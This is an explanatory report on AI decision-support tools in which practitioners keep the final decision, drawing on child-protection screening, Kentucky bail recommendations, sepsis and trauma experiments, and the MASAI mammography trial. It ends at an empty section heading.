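# AI Decision Support with the Practitioner as Final Decision-Maker

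## What is AI decision support, and what does the practitioner do in it?

AI decision support is software whose output a person considers before making the final decision. That person is usually a practitioner, someone trained in the relevant field, such as a doctor, a social worker or a judge. The output may be a risk score, a warning, a proposed treatment or a page of draft text. Judges in Wisconsin, for example, can consult a risk assessment called COMPAS when they sentence an offender. In 2016 the state's Supreme Court described it as "merely one tool available to a court at the time of sentencing" (quoted in Crootof, Kaminski and Price, *Humans in the Loop*, 2023).

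*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) describes how a county in Colorado used such a tool in child protection. A hotline worker wrote down each report of suspected abuse or neglect, and a team of about five social workers reviewed it the next weekday morning. One looked through the family's records while another typed notes, and someone read the caller's account aloud. A team member, usually the supervisor, opened the tool only after this, and it displayed a score from 1 to 20 for every child in the household. The team talked until its members agreed on whether to send an investigator to the family. They sent one in about 30 percent of cases.

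The score stands for the chance that the agency will place the child in foster care within two years. At a score of 1 that chance was below 0.5 percent, at 15 it was 14 percent, and at 20 it was 48 percent. The developers fitted the model to about 500,000 past records, and most of its predictive power comes from the household's earlier dealings with child protection. The model does not use the allegation the team has just heard, because the text of new reports does not reach the state servers where the model runs.

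The workers' training included examples in which the law determined whether to investigate, regardless of the score. If a child has no history with the agency but the caller clearly alleges sexual abuse, state law requires an investigation. A child with a long history would probably score high, yet the team should not investigate if the new report describes nothing that the law counts as abuse or neglect. Nobody had to open the tool, but teams noted its score in at least 73 percent of the cases where they could see one.

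### The steps of a decision

Deciding whether to investigate involves several pieces of work. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) gave engineers a way to divide such work into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying out the action. Writers on medical AI still use this division. In the Colorado case, people and software share the four functions as follows.

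| Function | What the people do | What the software does |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Write down the allegation, look up records | Retrieves the household's past records |
| Analysing it | Weigh the allegation against the family's history | Condenses the history into a score |
| Selecting a decision | Agree whether to investigate | Nothing |
| Carrying out the action | Visit the family | Nothing |

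Designers can automate each function to a different degree. Parasuraman and his co-authors used a ten-degree scale from full human control to full machine control. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) gives the example of a system that carries out the user's chosen action entirely by itself (the tenth degree), then only suggests what the user might learn from the data (the fourth). A single label such as "partly automated" would hide that difference.

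The same division applies to quite different work, such as comparing the medicines a patient was already taking with the new prescriptions when a hospital admits them. *AI-Based Automation for Medication Reconciliation*, a review of software for this task, treats compiling the medication history as acquisition, spotting discrepancies as analysis, and deciding what to do about each one as selection. Updating the list and telling the rest of the team would be the action. A hospital could use software for acquisition and analysis and have a pharmacist handle selection.

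Moving one function along the scale can change the practitioner's job considerably. Call screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have used a related score since August 2016, according to the county's page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*. Some referrals were marked "auto screen-in", which made an investigation the default, though staff could still decide against one. The software was therefore used in the selection step, unlike the Colorado tool. The county's *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) reports that staff followed the default in 61 percent of these referrals between December 2016 and November 2018.

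Timing and access to information also matter, and *Dimensions of Human-Machine Combination* (Wilson, Natali and colleagues, 2025) lists both among eight ways in which arrangements of people and software differ. The Colorado workers heard the allegation before they saw the score, and they could look up nearly everything the model used. The model had the advantage of summarising a long file at once, but the workers also knew why somebody had called.

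### A human in the loop, or an AI in the loop?

People often describe any such arrangement as having a "human in the loop". Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues (2025), in *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?*, argue that the phrase covers two opposite arrangements. In the first, a human is in the loop of a machine's process. One of their examples is a system that recommends videos. A person may correct it when it shows something inappropriate, but the system uses the correction as one more input and continues to choose the videos. In the second, the AI is in the loop of a human's process, which would exist without it. In their example, a doctor prescribes oral steroids for a knee injury to a patient with diabetes, and software suggests that she reconsider because of the diabetes. She may keep the prescription because she thinks relieving acute pain matters more, or change it because she had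 not known about the diabetes.

This last point gives a usable test, and the Colorado case passes it. In Grimon and Mills's randomised trial, the tool showed no score for about half of the families, and the teams discussed those families as usual. They could still reach a decision without the score, whereas the tool without the teams would have produced only a number. Both this trial and a later one in Northampton County by Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, found benefits for children.

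Accuracy is a reasonable place to start when evaluating a machine that makes the decision itself, but when a practitioner decides, Natarajan and colleagues argue that the evaluation has to cover the whole process and its goals, such as patients' health. The practitioner can also introduce bias by misreading a sound output.

The line between automation and decision support is less clear than the two examples suggest. Natarajan and colleagues class fraud detection as automation, but they describe an AI that flags suspicious transactions for humans to confirm, which could also be called decision support. They also accept that one form can contain the other. For example, software might check for drug interactions largely by itself, as part of a diagnosis that a doctor controls. Writers also disagree on terms. Sokol, Fackler and Vogt (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Should Genuinely Support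 Clinical Reasoning and Decision Making*, use "human-in-the-loop" for tools whose recommendations a doctor accepts or rejects, while Kashima, Oyama and colleagues (2022), in *Trustworthy Human Computation*, use "algorithm-in-the-loop" for decision support. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, would drop the loop metaphor altogether, because instructions in a robot's control loop return to the place the sensor readings came from, and a decision about a person has no such return path. Their objection is fair, but the question of who decides remains, and "AI in the loop" still describes this report's subject, where the practitioner decides.

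Some uses of AI in professional work are not decision support. Software that outlines organs on a scan saves labour without advising on a decision, and *Real-World Barriers to and Facilitators of Implementing AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, a review of hospital tools, excludes such software for that reason. This kind of use is common. In *Real-world implementation patterns and perceptions of artificial intelligence in radiation oncology*, a survey, 41 of 68 AI users said they used AI only to automate tasks. Sixteen said it informed patient care, three said it drove decisions, and eight were unsure what part it played. *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right*, a legal analysis of automated medical decisions, also distinguishes tools that assist from systems that make the medical decision themselves and ask for human input only in certain instances.

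### What the software produces and how practitioners respond

A score places a case on a scale, as the Colorado tool did, but doesn't set the number that should prompt action. A flag marks a case for attention without specifying what to do. An outline around a dark patch on a dental X-ray is a flag. The dentist looks again and may find decay or a shadow. A recommendation names a decision or action, such as "fill this tooth". *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* puts annotations and alerts one level below recommendations, which a clinician must explicitly approve. A draft is text that a model writes and a practitioner edits, approves or rejects, such as a reply to a patient's question that a nurse corrects before sending.

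These categories overlap. A score becomes close to a recommendation once an agency attaches a default to it, as Allegheny County did. Sokol and colleagues go further and call "decision support" a misnomer for most current medical tools, because the tools give doctors finished conclusions that compete with the doctors' own judgement.

An override is a practitioner's decision that departs from the model's recommendation or from the action its score implies. In Allegheny County, staff overrode the default in 39 percent of marked referrals. That figure alone is not enough to judge whether they were right. Some of those families may have needed a visit, while staff may have spared others an investigation that would have found nothing.

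Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, or to miss what the machine does not flag. For example, a social worker might read a score of 2 and stop listening to a serious allegation, or a dentist might examine only the outlined tooth and overlook decay in the next one. Researchers disagree about how prone experts are to this bias, and the survey of explainable AI mentioned above found studies of similar systems that reached opposite conclusions.

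The aim is appropriate reliance, which means following the model when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. A doctor who always follows a model that is right nine times in ten will be right just as often, but she contributes nothing. To do better, she has to recognise some of the model's errors without rejecting too many of its correct answers.

### How to read a model's accuracy

Suppose an agency receives reports about 1,000 children, 100 of whom are in danger, and a model flags some of the cases. Sensitivity is the share of endangered children the model flags. If it flags 80 of the 100, its sensitivity is 80 percent, and it misses 20. Specificity is the share of the other children it does not flag. If it leaves 810 of those 900 unflagged, its specificity is 90 percent. The remaining 90 are false positives, children flagged although they are not in danger.

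The team would face 170 flags, 90 of them wrong, even though both percentages look respectable. The share of wrong flags grows when danger is rarer. If 20 in 1,000 children were endangered, a model with the same sensitivity and specificity would produce 16 correct flags and 98 false ones. A practitioner who has learned to doubt most flags may therefore be responding sensibly, even if the model's headline figures are good.

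Lowering the threshold for flagging a case catches more of the real cases but usually produces more false positives too. Crootof and colleagues give the example of a model that classifies photographs of skin. If it is set to find more cancers, it will also classify more harmless spots as cancerous. Where to set the threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is, which accuracy figures don't measure.

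Grimon and Mills report that the Colorado model had an area under the curve of 0.76, a measure that does not depend on a cutoff score. If one picks at random a child whom the agency later removed and a child whom it did not, the model rates the removed child as higher risk about 76 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Even so, slightly more than half of the children with the top score of 20 would not enter foster care within two years. The developers chose foster care as the outcome because it was one of the firmer signs of serious concern in the agency's records, but it is not the same as harm, so a child counted as a "false positive" could still be in danger.

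### Why leave the decision with a person?

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of some systems, and official bodies often treat the need for it as obvious. CNIL (2024), the French data protection authority, holds that algorithms cannot fully replace human judgement when a decision depends on ethics, social context and long-term consequences, as in the justice system. But EDPS (2025), the data protection supervisor for the EU's own institutions, warns that adding a human does not by itself ensure better outcomes. The usual reasons for keeping a human involved can be tested against evidence.

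The most concrete reason for leaving the final decision to practitioners is that they know facts the model lacks. Crootof and colleagues imagine software that estimates a treatment's risk assuming that blood transfusions are available. The estimate is wrong for a Jehovah's Witness who refuses transfusions, but a doctor who knows the patient can correct for that. In Colorado, the model did not have the allegation itself. Some of these gaps exist only because of how agencies store data, and a later model might well have the text of the call. Practitioners can also be too quick to make exceptions for special circumstances, and Crootof and colleagues note that if everyone does this, the system loses the fairness of treating like cases alike.

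People also expect the practitioner to catch errors. Michigan once let a system called MIDAS accuse people of unemployment fraud and begin taking their wages and tax refunds with no human involved. A later audit found that 93 percent of those accusations were wrong, compared with 44 percent when a human reviewer took part. The comparison favours human review, but the two sets of cases may have differed in other ways, and reviewers who are wrong in 44 percent of fraud findings are a poor safeguard.

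Another reason to leave the final decision to a practitioner is the wish for someone who can answer for it. A person who loses a benefit or custody of a child can ask a practitioner for reasons and dispute them, and some hold that fully automating such a decision offends human dignity, however accurate the result. Sokol and colleagues add that the doctor remains responsible when software only assists, whereas full automation leaves it unclear who is responsible. This argument is harder to test than the others. Crootof and colleagues observe that a regulator may want a human involved even if performance suffers somewhat, so a more accurate model would not by itself defeat the argument. It also depends on the practitioner having real influence over the decision. Someone who merely signs off on a result can supply reasons afterwards, and the person affected may have no way to tell that this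 happened.

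## When does an AI output inform a decision, and when does it direct it?

Practitioners can be free to reject an AI output and still follow it for reasons that have little to do with the case. Bail decisions in Kentucky are an example. After an arrest, a court officer phones a judge and describes the defendant and the alleged offence. Within a few minutes, the judge decides whether the defendant must post money to leave jail. From June 2011, state law recommended release without money bail for most defendants. A judge who disagreed had to give a reason, but it could be as short as "flight risk". Judges still made the final decisions, but *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) found that the recommendation changed many of them.

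An AI output informs a decision by changing what the practitioner knows or believes about the case. It directs a decision by making one choice easier or safer for the practitioner than another, whatever the facts. Many outputs do both. The practitioner's formal authority therefore doesn't settle whether an output informs or directs the decision.

### Five outputs for one defendant

*Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) reproduces the checklist that Kentucky officers used to score defendants. A defendant who has another case pending (7 points), once missed a court date (2), has misdemeanour convictions (2) and has a history of drug abuse (2) would score 13 out of a possible 24. Scores up to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate, and 14 or more as high. Software could present this defendant to a judge in at least five ways.

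| Output | What the judge receives | What the judge still has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Organised information | A summary of the pending case, missed court date, convictions and drug history | How risky the defendant is, and whether the risk justifies money bail |
| Score | "13 out of 24" or "moderate risk" | Whether the risk justifies money bail |
| Flag | A mark beside the pending case | What the pending case means for this decision |
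| Recommendation | "No money bail" | Whether to accept it |
| Pre-filled decision | A release order that needs only a signature | Whether to stop and change it |

Kentucky's judges heard the risk level (though not the points) and later the recommendation as well. The flag and the pre-filled order are hypothetical.

A recommendation adds a value judgement to the score, because somebody has to decide how much risk justifies money bail. Before the 2011 law, judges set no money bail in 32 percent of cases. Albright calculates that a no-money-bail recommendation matching this practice would have covered only defendants with fewer than 4 points. The legislature wanted fewer people in jail, so it set the cutoff on the same checklist at fewer than 14 points, which covered about 90 percent of cases.

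Organised information can also steer a decision, because somebody chooses what to include. Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, tested displays for teams treating badly injured children. One surgical resident worried that a summary could emphasise the wrong finding or make something it left out seem less important. But a clinician who disagrees with a summary can keep looking, and doesn't have to argue against a proposed treatment.

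### The Kentucky bail experiment

Agencies often introduce a prediction and a recommendation together, making it hard to tell which one changed decisions. In Kentucky, officers were already scoring defendants and could tell judges the risk level before 8 June 2011, when a new law, House Bill 463, added a recommendation of no money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants. High-risk defendants got no recommendation, and the scoring stayed the same. Albright studied about 131,000 first bail decisions from March 2011 to June 2013. The data exclude offences for which the same law required police to issue citations instead of making arrests, since that change would have altered the mix of cases.

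In one comparison, release without money bail rose after the law by 15 percentage points among low- and moderate-risk defendants, from 31 percent, an increase of about half. There was no similar rise among high-risk defendants. Judges still required money bail in roughly half of the cases where the law recommended against it.

Albright also compared defendants on either side of the cut-off. Those with 13 and 14 points pose almost the same risk, but only those with 13 got the recommendation. Judges also heard "moderate" for 13 points and "high" for 14, and defendants with 14 points more often had felony convictions. Because these differences already existed before the law, Albright could subtract their effect. The gap in lenient decisions at the cut-off was 6.5 percentage points before the law and 12.7 after it, so the recommendation appeared to add 6.2 percentage points. That is an increase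 of about 40 percent over the 16 percent of defendants with 14 points for whom judges set no money bail.

The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which some may have ignored before, so the recommendation may not explain all of the change in their decisions. To estimate how often judges had already used the level, Albright looked at the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the recommendation is the same on both sides. The gap in lenient decisions there was 7.9 percentage points before the law and 9.9 after it. If judges who started considering the level responded to it as the others did, judges had used it in about 80 percent of cases before the law. After adjusting for the other 20 percent, Albright estimates that the recommendation increased lenient decisions by 4.6 to 6.2 percentage points, or 30 to 40 percent, for cases near the cut-off.

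A separate check supports the same conclusion. Some defendants faced only misdemeanour charges and scored zero, so judges would have known they were low risk without any label. Lenient decisions for this group still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66 percent.

### Why would a recommendation change a decision?

If a recommendation only passed on a prediction, it should have had no effect on a judge who already knew the risk level. Albright proposes that the recommendation made mistakes less damaging to the judge. People can see the mistake when a released defendant commits a crime, but they probably can't see when a judge has jailed someone unnecessarily, because nobody can observe what that defendant would have done if released.

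Albright's model turns this into a rule. The judge sets money bail when

p × M > q × D

where p is the chance that a released defendant will commit an offence or miss court, and M is what that would cost the judge in reputation. On the other side, q is the chance that a defendant who gets money bail will stay in jail, and D is the cost to the judge of jailing someone. Suppose that q is 50 percent, D is 2 and M is 10. The judge will require money whenever p is above 10 percent. If a recommendation to release halves M to 5, because the judge can point to the law, p has to exceed 20 percent. The judge becomes more lenient without changing their mind about the defendant. As Albright told McKay, "some of the blame for a lenient choice may go to the legislature".

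The same reasoning predicts that releasing a defendant will feel riskier when the algorithm has recommended detention than when there is no recommendation. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* reports evidence that fits this prediction. Judges facing competitive re-election races were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, and returned to their usual rate shortly afterwards. Pretrial misconduct hardly changed.

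The Kentucky data are good evidence that recommendations do more than convey predictions, but they can't show what judges were thinking. Judges may have respected the recommendation because it came from the legislature, in which case a software company's advice might carry less weight. Having to give even a short reason for an override may also have influenced them. The size of the effect doesn't establish whether the additional releases were good decisions.

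### What turns information into direction?

A risk threshold can direct decisions even when crossing it doesn't change the recommendation. At Kentucky's boundary between low and moderate risk, one extra point changed the label but not the recommended action, yet the share of lenient decisions fell by about 10 percentage points. If judges had heard the scores rather than the labels, they might have treated a 5 and a 6 as nearly the same.

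Defaults, such as Allegheny County's "auto screen-in", go further toward directing a decision because the outcome follows unless somebody steps in. A pre-filled form has a similar effect because signing it takes less effort than rewriting it.

When practitioners must justify only overrides, disagreeing with the tool takes more work than agreeing. Kentucky's requirement was light, but a hospital could require a written explanation that colleagues might later read. Asking for a reason in both cases would remove the imbalance but add paperwork. Performance targets can bring the imbalance back. If a manager ranks social workers by how often they depart from a tool, a worker who is unsure about a case has a reason to agree with the tool that is unrelated to the child.

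Time pressure makes this worse, because checking an output takes longer than accepting it. Mastrianni and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which non-experts saw a risk prediction at the start of a task. They moved further away from wrong predictions when they had longer to decide. In Mastrianni and colleagues' own study, some trauma clinicians feared that ignoring a recommendation could make teammates distrust them or lead to legal trouble. A surgical resident expected to be more afraid of contradicting the AI in a real emergency, because the resident assumed its developers had trained it on the best standard.

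### A practical test

To judge whether a tool informs a decision or directs it, it helps to ask how much harder it is for the practitioner to disagree with the output than to agree, and whether the practitioner could reach a decision without it. Disagreeing may take more time and paperwork, and may expose the practitioner to blame if things go wrong.

The child protection tool in Colorado informed decisions rather than directing them, since no action followed automatically from a score and teams could decide without one. Kentucky's judges could also decide without the recommendation, as they had before June 2011, but disagreeing with it became harder. A doctor who has no time to review the hundreds of measurements behind a treatment recommendation may be unable to decide independently. If so, the tool directs her decision even if she can reject the recommendation with one click. Courts face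 a similar problem when they ask whether a score legally counts as a decision.

Asking practitioners may not be enough, since people don't always notice what influences them. An agency can also look at its records, as Albright did. If decisions change sharply at a cut-off but the cases on either side barely differ, the cut-off is probably determining some of the decisions.

An AI output is sometimes meant to direct decisions. Kentucky's legislature wanted judges to be more lenient, and used the recommendation to encourage this without removing their discretion. Directing decisions can also be justified where practitioners tend to make mistakes when they depart from a model. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2022) found that 90 percent of the bail judges it studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. But an agency that wants to direct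 decisions should say so, and should defend the policy behind the recommendation as well as the accuracy of the prediction.

### The case against giving a recommendation first

Some researchers think decision support should usually avoid recommendations. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) compares two imaginary friends. Bluster always tells you what to do and then defends that advice. Prudence asks what you are considering and gives you evidence for and against it. Most decision support resembles Bluster. Miller argues that adding an explanation doesn't help much, because it usually covers only why the recommended answer is right and the others are wrong.

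Miller's argument is based on how people make difficult decisions. A doctor notices symptoms, thinks of possible causes, and looks for evidence that would support or rule out each one. A recommendation interrupts this by making her decide whether to trust the software instead. She may fixate on its answer, or ignore it and get no help. Miller cites a study of trainee anaesthetists in which those who fixated on one diagnosis did badly, but those who simply kept an open mind did little better. The best started with a diagnosis and looked for evidence against it.

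Miller's alternative is "evaluative AI", which gives evidence for and against each option and lets the practitioner choose which options to explore. In a skin lesion example, software narrows seven possible diagnoses to three. The doctor chooses to explore basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer. The lesion's colour, scarring, occasional bleeding and position on the back count in favour of it, while its asymmetric shape, itchiness and recent change of colour count against it. She can then compare the other two. The software still steers her by leaving out four diagnoses, but she doesn't have to start with the diagnosis it rates most likely.

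In *Beyond End Predictions*, Buçinca, Chouldechova and colleagues add that developers often build tools around a final prediction because suitable data are available, without first finding out what practitioners need help with. They also worry about learning, citing an experiment in which people learned about the subject from a model's explanations only when they didn't see its answer.

Clinicians have helped design tools like this. *Designing for Complementarity* (Rubegni, Ayoub and colleagues, 2024) describes a Swiss prototype for diagnosing thyroid disease that can show similar past cases and how different test results would change the assessment, but doesn't recommend a diagnosis. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues, 2025) reports on an 18-month study of a Norwegian team developing software that estimates an infant's risk of cerebral palsy from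 a video. Technical explanations of the model didn't satisfy the clinicians, but they began to trust its predictions when a simple graph let them compare each one with their own assessment. The trial involved only nine infants, and clinicians saw the predictions after deciding on treatment, so it provides better evidence about trust than about whether the software improves decisions.

There are two main replies to Miller. The first is that weighing evidence takes time and effort, as Miller accepts, so evaluative AI is a poor fit for quick or very frequent decisions. Practitioners might also ignore the evidence, just as they often ignore explanations. The second is that withholding a reliable recommendation can reduce accuracy. If a model is right in 95 cases out of 100 and a doctor who sees only the evidence is right in 85, hiding the model's answer could harm patients. How often this happens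 depends on what doctors do with the answer when they see it, which researchers have begun to test.

### Does the alternative work better?

In *From Evidence to Decision* (2024), people who received evidence about competing hypotheses made more accurate decisions than those who received a recommendation with an explanation. The evidence group relied less on the model when it was wrong, but also slightly less when it was right. In *Beyond Recommendations* (2024), Zelun Tony Zhang and colleagues studied pilots choosing where to divert a flight. Recommendations narrowed the pilots' thinking. They also didn't save time compared with continuous support during the flight, because the pilots had to review them. *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI* (2025), which discusses the same work, reports that pilots decided faster when they had both recommendations and continuous support.

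Newer experiments give less support to a general rule against recommendations. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) gave 290 members of the public sets of 16 words and asked whether a particular theme was present. Some got a recommendation from an AI that was right 70 percent of the time, while others could explore the evidence without one. Overall accuracy was about the same, but people with evidence alone took 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 seconds for those with a simple recommendation.

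The recommendation did change how much evidence people required before answering "yes". Benk and Miller measured this with a quantity from signal detection theory, c = −0.5 × [Z(H) + Z(F)]. H is the share of real themes a person accepts, F is the share of false themes they accept, and Z converts each share to a position on the normal curve. A lower c means the person accepts themes on weaker evidence. All three designs with a recommendation lowered c compared with no AI, and adding an explanation lowered it most. Showing evidence without a recommendation made no significant difference.

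This matters when one kind of error is worse than the other. Suppose a forensic analyst examines 100 real matches and 100 false ones. Accepting 90 of the real matches and 30 of the false ones gives the same accuracy as accepting 80 and 20, but leads to ten more false accusations. Word puzzles are very different from forensic work, though, and the participants who knew more about the task were still members of the public.

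In the largest recent test, physicians did better with an AI recommendation. For *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) gave 228 critical care physicians difficult cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The physicians chose how much fluid to give and whether to use drugs that raise blood pressure. A panel of five experts had already rated every choice.

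| What the physicians saw | Share of decisions rated optimal |
|---|---|
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% |
| No AI advice | 47.1% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% |

Only the difference between the recommendation and the options to avoid was statistically significant. The result is still striking, because physicians who always followed the recommendations would have made an optimal choice in just 31.8 percent of decisions. In practice, physicians often chose a treatment close to the recommended one, for example by accepting the fluids but changing the drugs. One reported thinking about the case for longer because it felt as if somebody was "watching over me judging my decision". Several who saw a list of options were confused when the options conflicted.

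The recommendations steered physicians too. Physicians chose the exact treatment named by the AI in 26.8 percent of decisions, compared with 8 percent without advice, and this shift was not significantly smaller when the advice was bad. The study also does not test Miller's proposal directly, because the lists offered alternative treatments without evidence for and against each one. Physicians therefore had more options but little more information for comparing them.

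Mastrianni and colleagues came closer to testing information by itself. They gave 35 trauma clinicians simulated emergencies and asked whether each child needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. When AI provided a summary and a recommendation, the odds of a correct decision were 1.8 times as high as with no AI. A summary alone brought no significant improvement, but the two kinds of support didn't differ significantly. The recommendation itself may explain only part of the benefit, because the answers clinicians settled on before it appeared were already right 64 percent of the time, compared with 55 percent at the same stage with a summary alone.

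Easy access to evidence may help whether or not the AI makes a recommendation. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people could open the underlying evidence alongside the AI's prediction. When they used the evidence, they relied less on the AI's advice and felt more confident, although people who choose to open it may already be more careful.

These results suggest that the timing of a tool's recommendations matters more than whether it makes them. Zhang's pilots benefited from a recommendation when they already had a preferred option to check against it, and Zhang (2025), in *Using Imperfect AI to Support High-Stakes Decisions*, proposes introducing recommendations towards the end of the process. This is harder in an emergency, where the software receives information at about the same time as the team. In Mastrianni's experiment, the recommendation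 came at the end of each case, and in 134 of 408 decisions the clinicians had answered and moved on before it appeared.

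## How should a model flag cases for a practitioner?

Practitioners can disagree with a flag more easily than with a recommendation, because a flag doesn't tell them what to do. Flags still affect decisions, because practitioners don't have time to examine every case with equal care and they spend more of it on flagged cases. The designer has to choose which cases the model flags, how high the risk must be before it flags one, who sees the flag, when they see it, and whether it interrupts their work.

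### Where to set the threshold

Suppose a clinic sees 1,000 patients, 20 of whom have a serious illness. A model with 90 percent sensitivity and 90 percent specificity flags 18 of the 20, along with 98 of the 980 healthy patients. About one in six of these 116 flags is correct. The other two ill patients are among the 884 the model does not flag.

The designer can raise or lower the threshold. The middle row below shows the model just described, and the other two rows use invented but plausible figures.

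| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Flags | Ill patients flagged | Ill patients missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 70% | 98% | 34 | 14 | 6 |
| Middle | 90% | 90% | 116 | 18 | 2 |
| Low | 95% | 80% | 215 | 19 | 1 |

If a clinician needs ten minutes to check each flag, checking them all takes just under 6 hours at the high threshold, 19 hours at the middle one and 36 hours at the low one. Moving from high to middle finds four more ill patients but adds 82 flags, or about 20 per patient. Moving from middle to low finds one more ill patient and adds 99 flags, which makes sense only if missing an ill patient is worse than 98 needless checks. It may well be worse if the check is a second look at a chart and the illness is deadly but treatable, but it probably isn't if the check is a biopsy.

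This calculation assumes that clinicians check the 215th flag as carefully as the first. Alert fatigue, the tendency to dismiss alerts after seeing many useless ones, could make that assumption false. If clinicians checked all 116 flags at the middle threshold but ignored a fifth of the 215 at the low one, they would reach fewer ill patients at the low threshold, about 15 compared with 18, even though it is more sensitive.

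Avoiding false flags has a drawback too, because the model can miss more ill patients. *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine* (Saleem, Zare Bidoki and colleagues, 2026) lists an Australian emergency department model with a specificity of 98.1 percent and a sensitivity of 10.8 percent. In the clinic above, it would give staff only about 21 flags to deal with, 19 of them for healthy patients, and would miss about 18 of the 20 ill patients.

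### What a missing flag does

Before the model runs, each patient in the example has a 1 in 50 chance of being ill. A flag raises that to about 1 in 6, and the absence of a flag lowers it to 1 in 442. A clinician therefore has reason to worry less about an unflagged patient.

The danger is to the two ill patients the model missed. Suppose a clinician without the model would have caught one of them by asking about an odd symptom. If the lack of a flag leads her not to ask, that patient is worse off than if the clinic had never bought the software. The model can still help overall, since it may flag several patients she would have missed. But an evaluation that follows up only flagged cases won't detect the harm to patients who weren't flagged.

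Designers can also use the influence of a low score on purpose, as researchers did in a large Swedish trial of breast cancer screening.

### The MASAI mammography trial

In European screening programmes, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The MASAI trial compared this with a procedure in which software helped to decide how many radiologists would read it. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*, describe how it worked:

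1. The software gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10.
2. Scans that scored 1 to 9 went to one radiologist, and scans that scored 10 went to two.
3. The radiologist saw the score from the start and read the scan. Only at the end did the radiologist switch on the software's marks around suspicious areas, which it provided for scores of 8 and above.
4. The radiologist decided whether to recall the woman for further tests, and could first refer a difficult case to a meeting of two radiologists.

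The score informed the radiologist, but it also determined how many readers a scan got. About 92 percent of scans in the AI group had one reader instead of two. The software itself therefore made a decision about staff time, though a radiologist still made the decision about the patient.

Hernström and colleagues showed the score early to create what they call a "beneficial bias". Radiologists who know that cancer is rare among low-scoring scans should raise fewer false alarms there, and knowing that it is more common among scans scored 10 should help them miss fewer cancers. The researchers showed the marks later so that radiologists would first search the image themselves.

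The software labelled about 1 percent of scans as extra-high risk. Radiologists were instructed to recall the women with these scans unless the finding was an obvious false positive, but they recalled only 38.9 percent of them.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reported the final results of the trial, which randomly assigned 105,934 women between April 2021 and December 2022 and excluded 19 from the analysis. The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening misses and doctors diagnose between screening rounds or within two years of the last round.

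| | AI-supported reading | Two readers, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Screen readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than a margin chosen in advance, in this case 20 percent. The interval cancer rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. Because the upper end is below 1.20, the researchers could rule out an increase of more than 20 percent at the usual level of confidence. The interval also includes 1, so the trial did not establish that AI reduces interval cancers. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*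 reported 12 percent fewer of them with AI (82 compared with 93), but a difference of that size could easily be due to chance. Evidence that AI is not much worse may be enough for a health service short of radiologists, since the AI group needed 44 percent fewer readings.

The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant, but most of it comes from the 76 extra cancers found at screening, as there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by those found at screening plus the interval cancers, which was 338 out of 420 with AI and 262 out of 355 without. Many of the extra cancers might otherwise have been found at a later screening, and some might never have caused harm. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the lowest-grade non-invasive cancers, which are a particular concern for overtreatment, but the lowest-grade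 invasive cancers increased from 67 to 100. Later screening rounds should show how much the earlier detection helped.

The trial tested the whole procedure, so it can't separate the effects of the score, the marks and the second reader. Hernström and colleagues cite two earlier studies, from Sweden and Hungary, in which adding AI to screening raised cancer detection by only 4 to 5 percent, compared with 29 percent in MASAI. They suggest the difference could come from the software or from how radiologists used it.

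A software update can also change which cases a fixed threshold flags. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* (2026) compared two versions of a mammography model on past scans. The older version gave the top score of 10 to 87.1 percent of the cancers that screening had found, and the newer version gave it to 93.5 percent. Under MASAI's rule, an update like this would send more of those cancers to two readers even if the threshold stayed the same. Both versions gave a 10 to only about 45 percent of interval cancers, so more than half of these harder cases would have gone to a single reader.

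Lund University reports that many Swedish regions have already begun using AI-supported screening. But in The ASCO Post's *Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity and Lowers Interval Cancer Rate*, Gommers says the trial does not support replacing health professionals, because at least one radiologist still has to read each scan.

### AI Consult in Kenya

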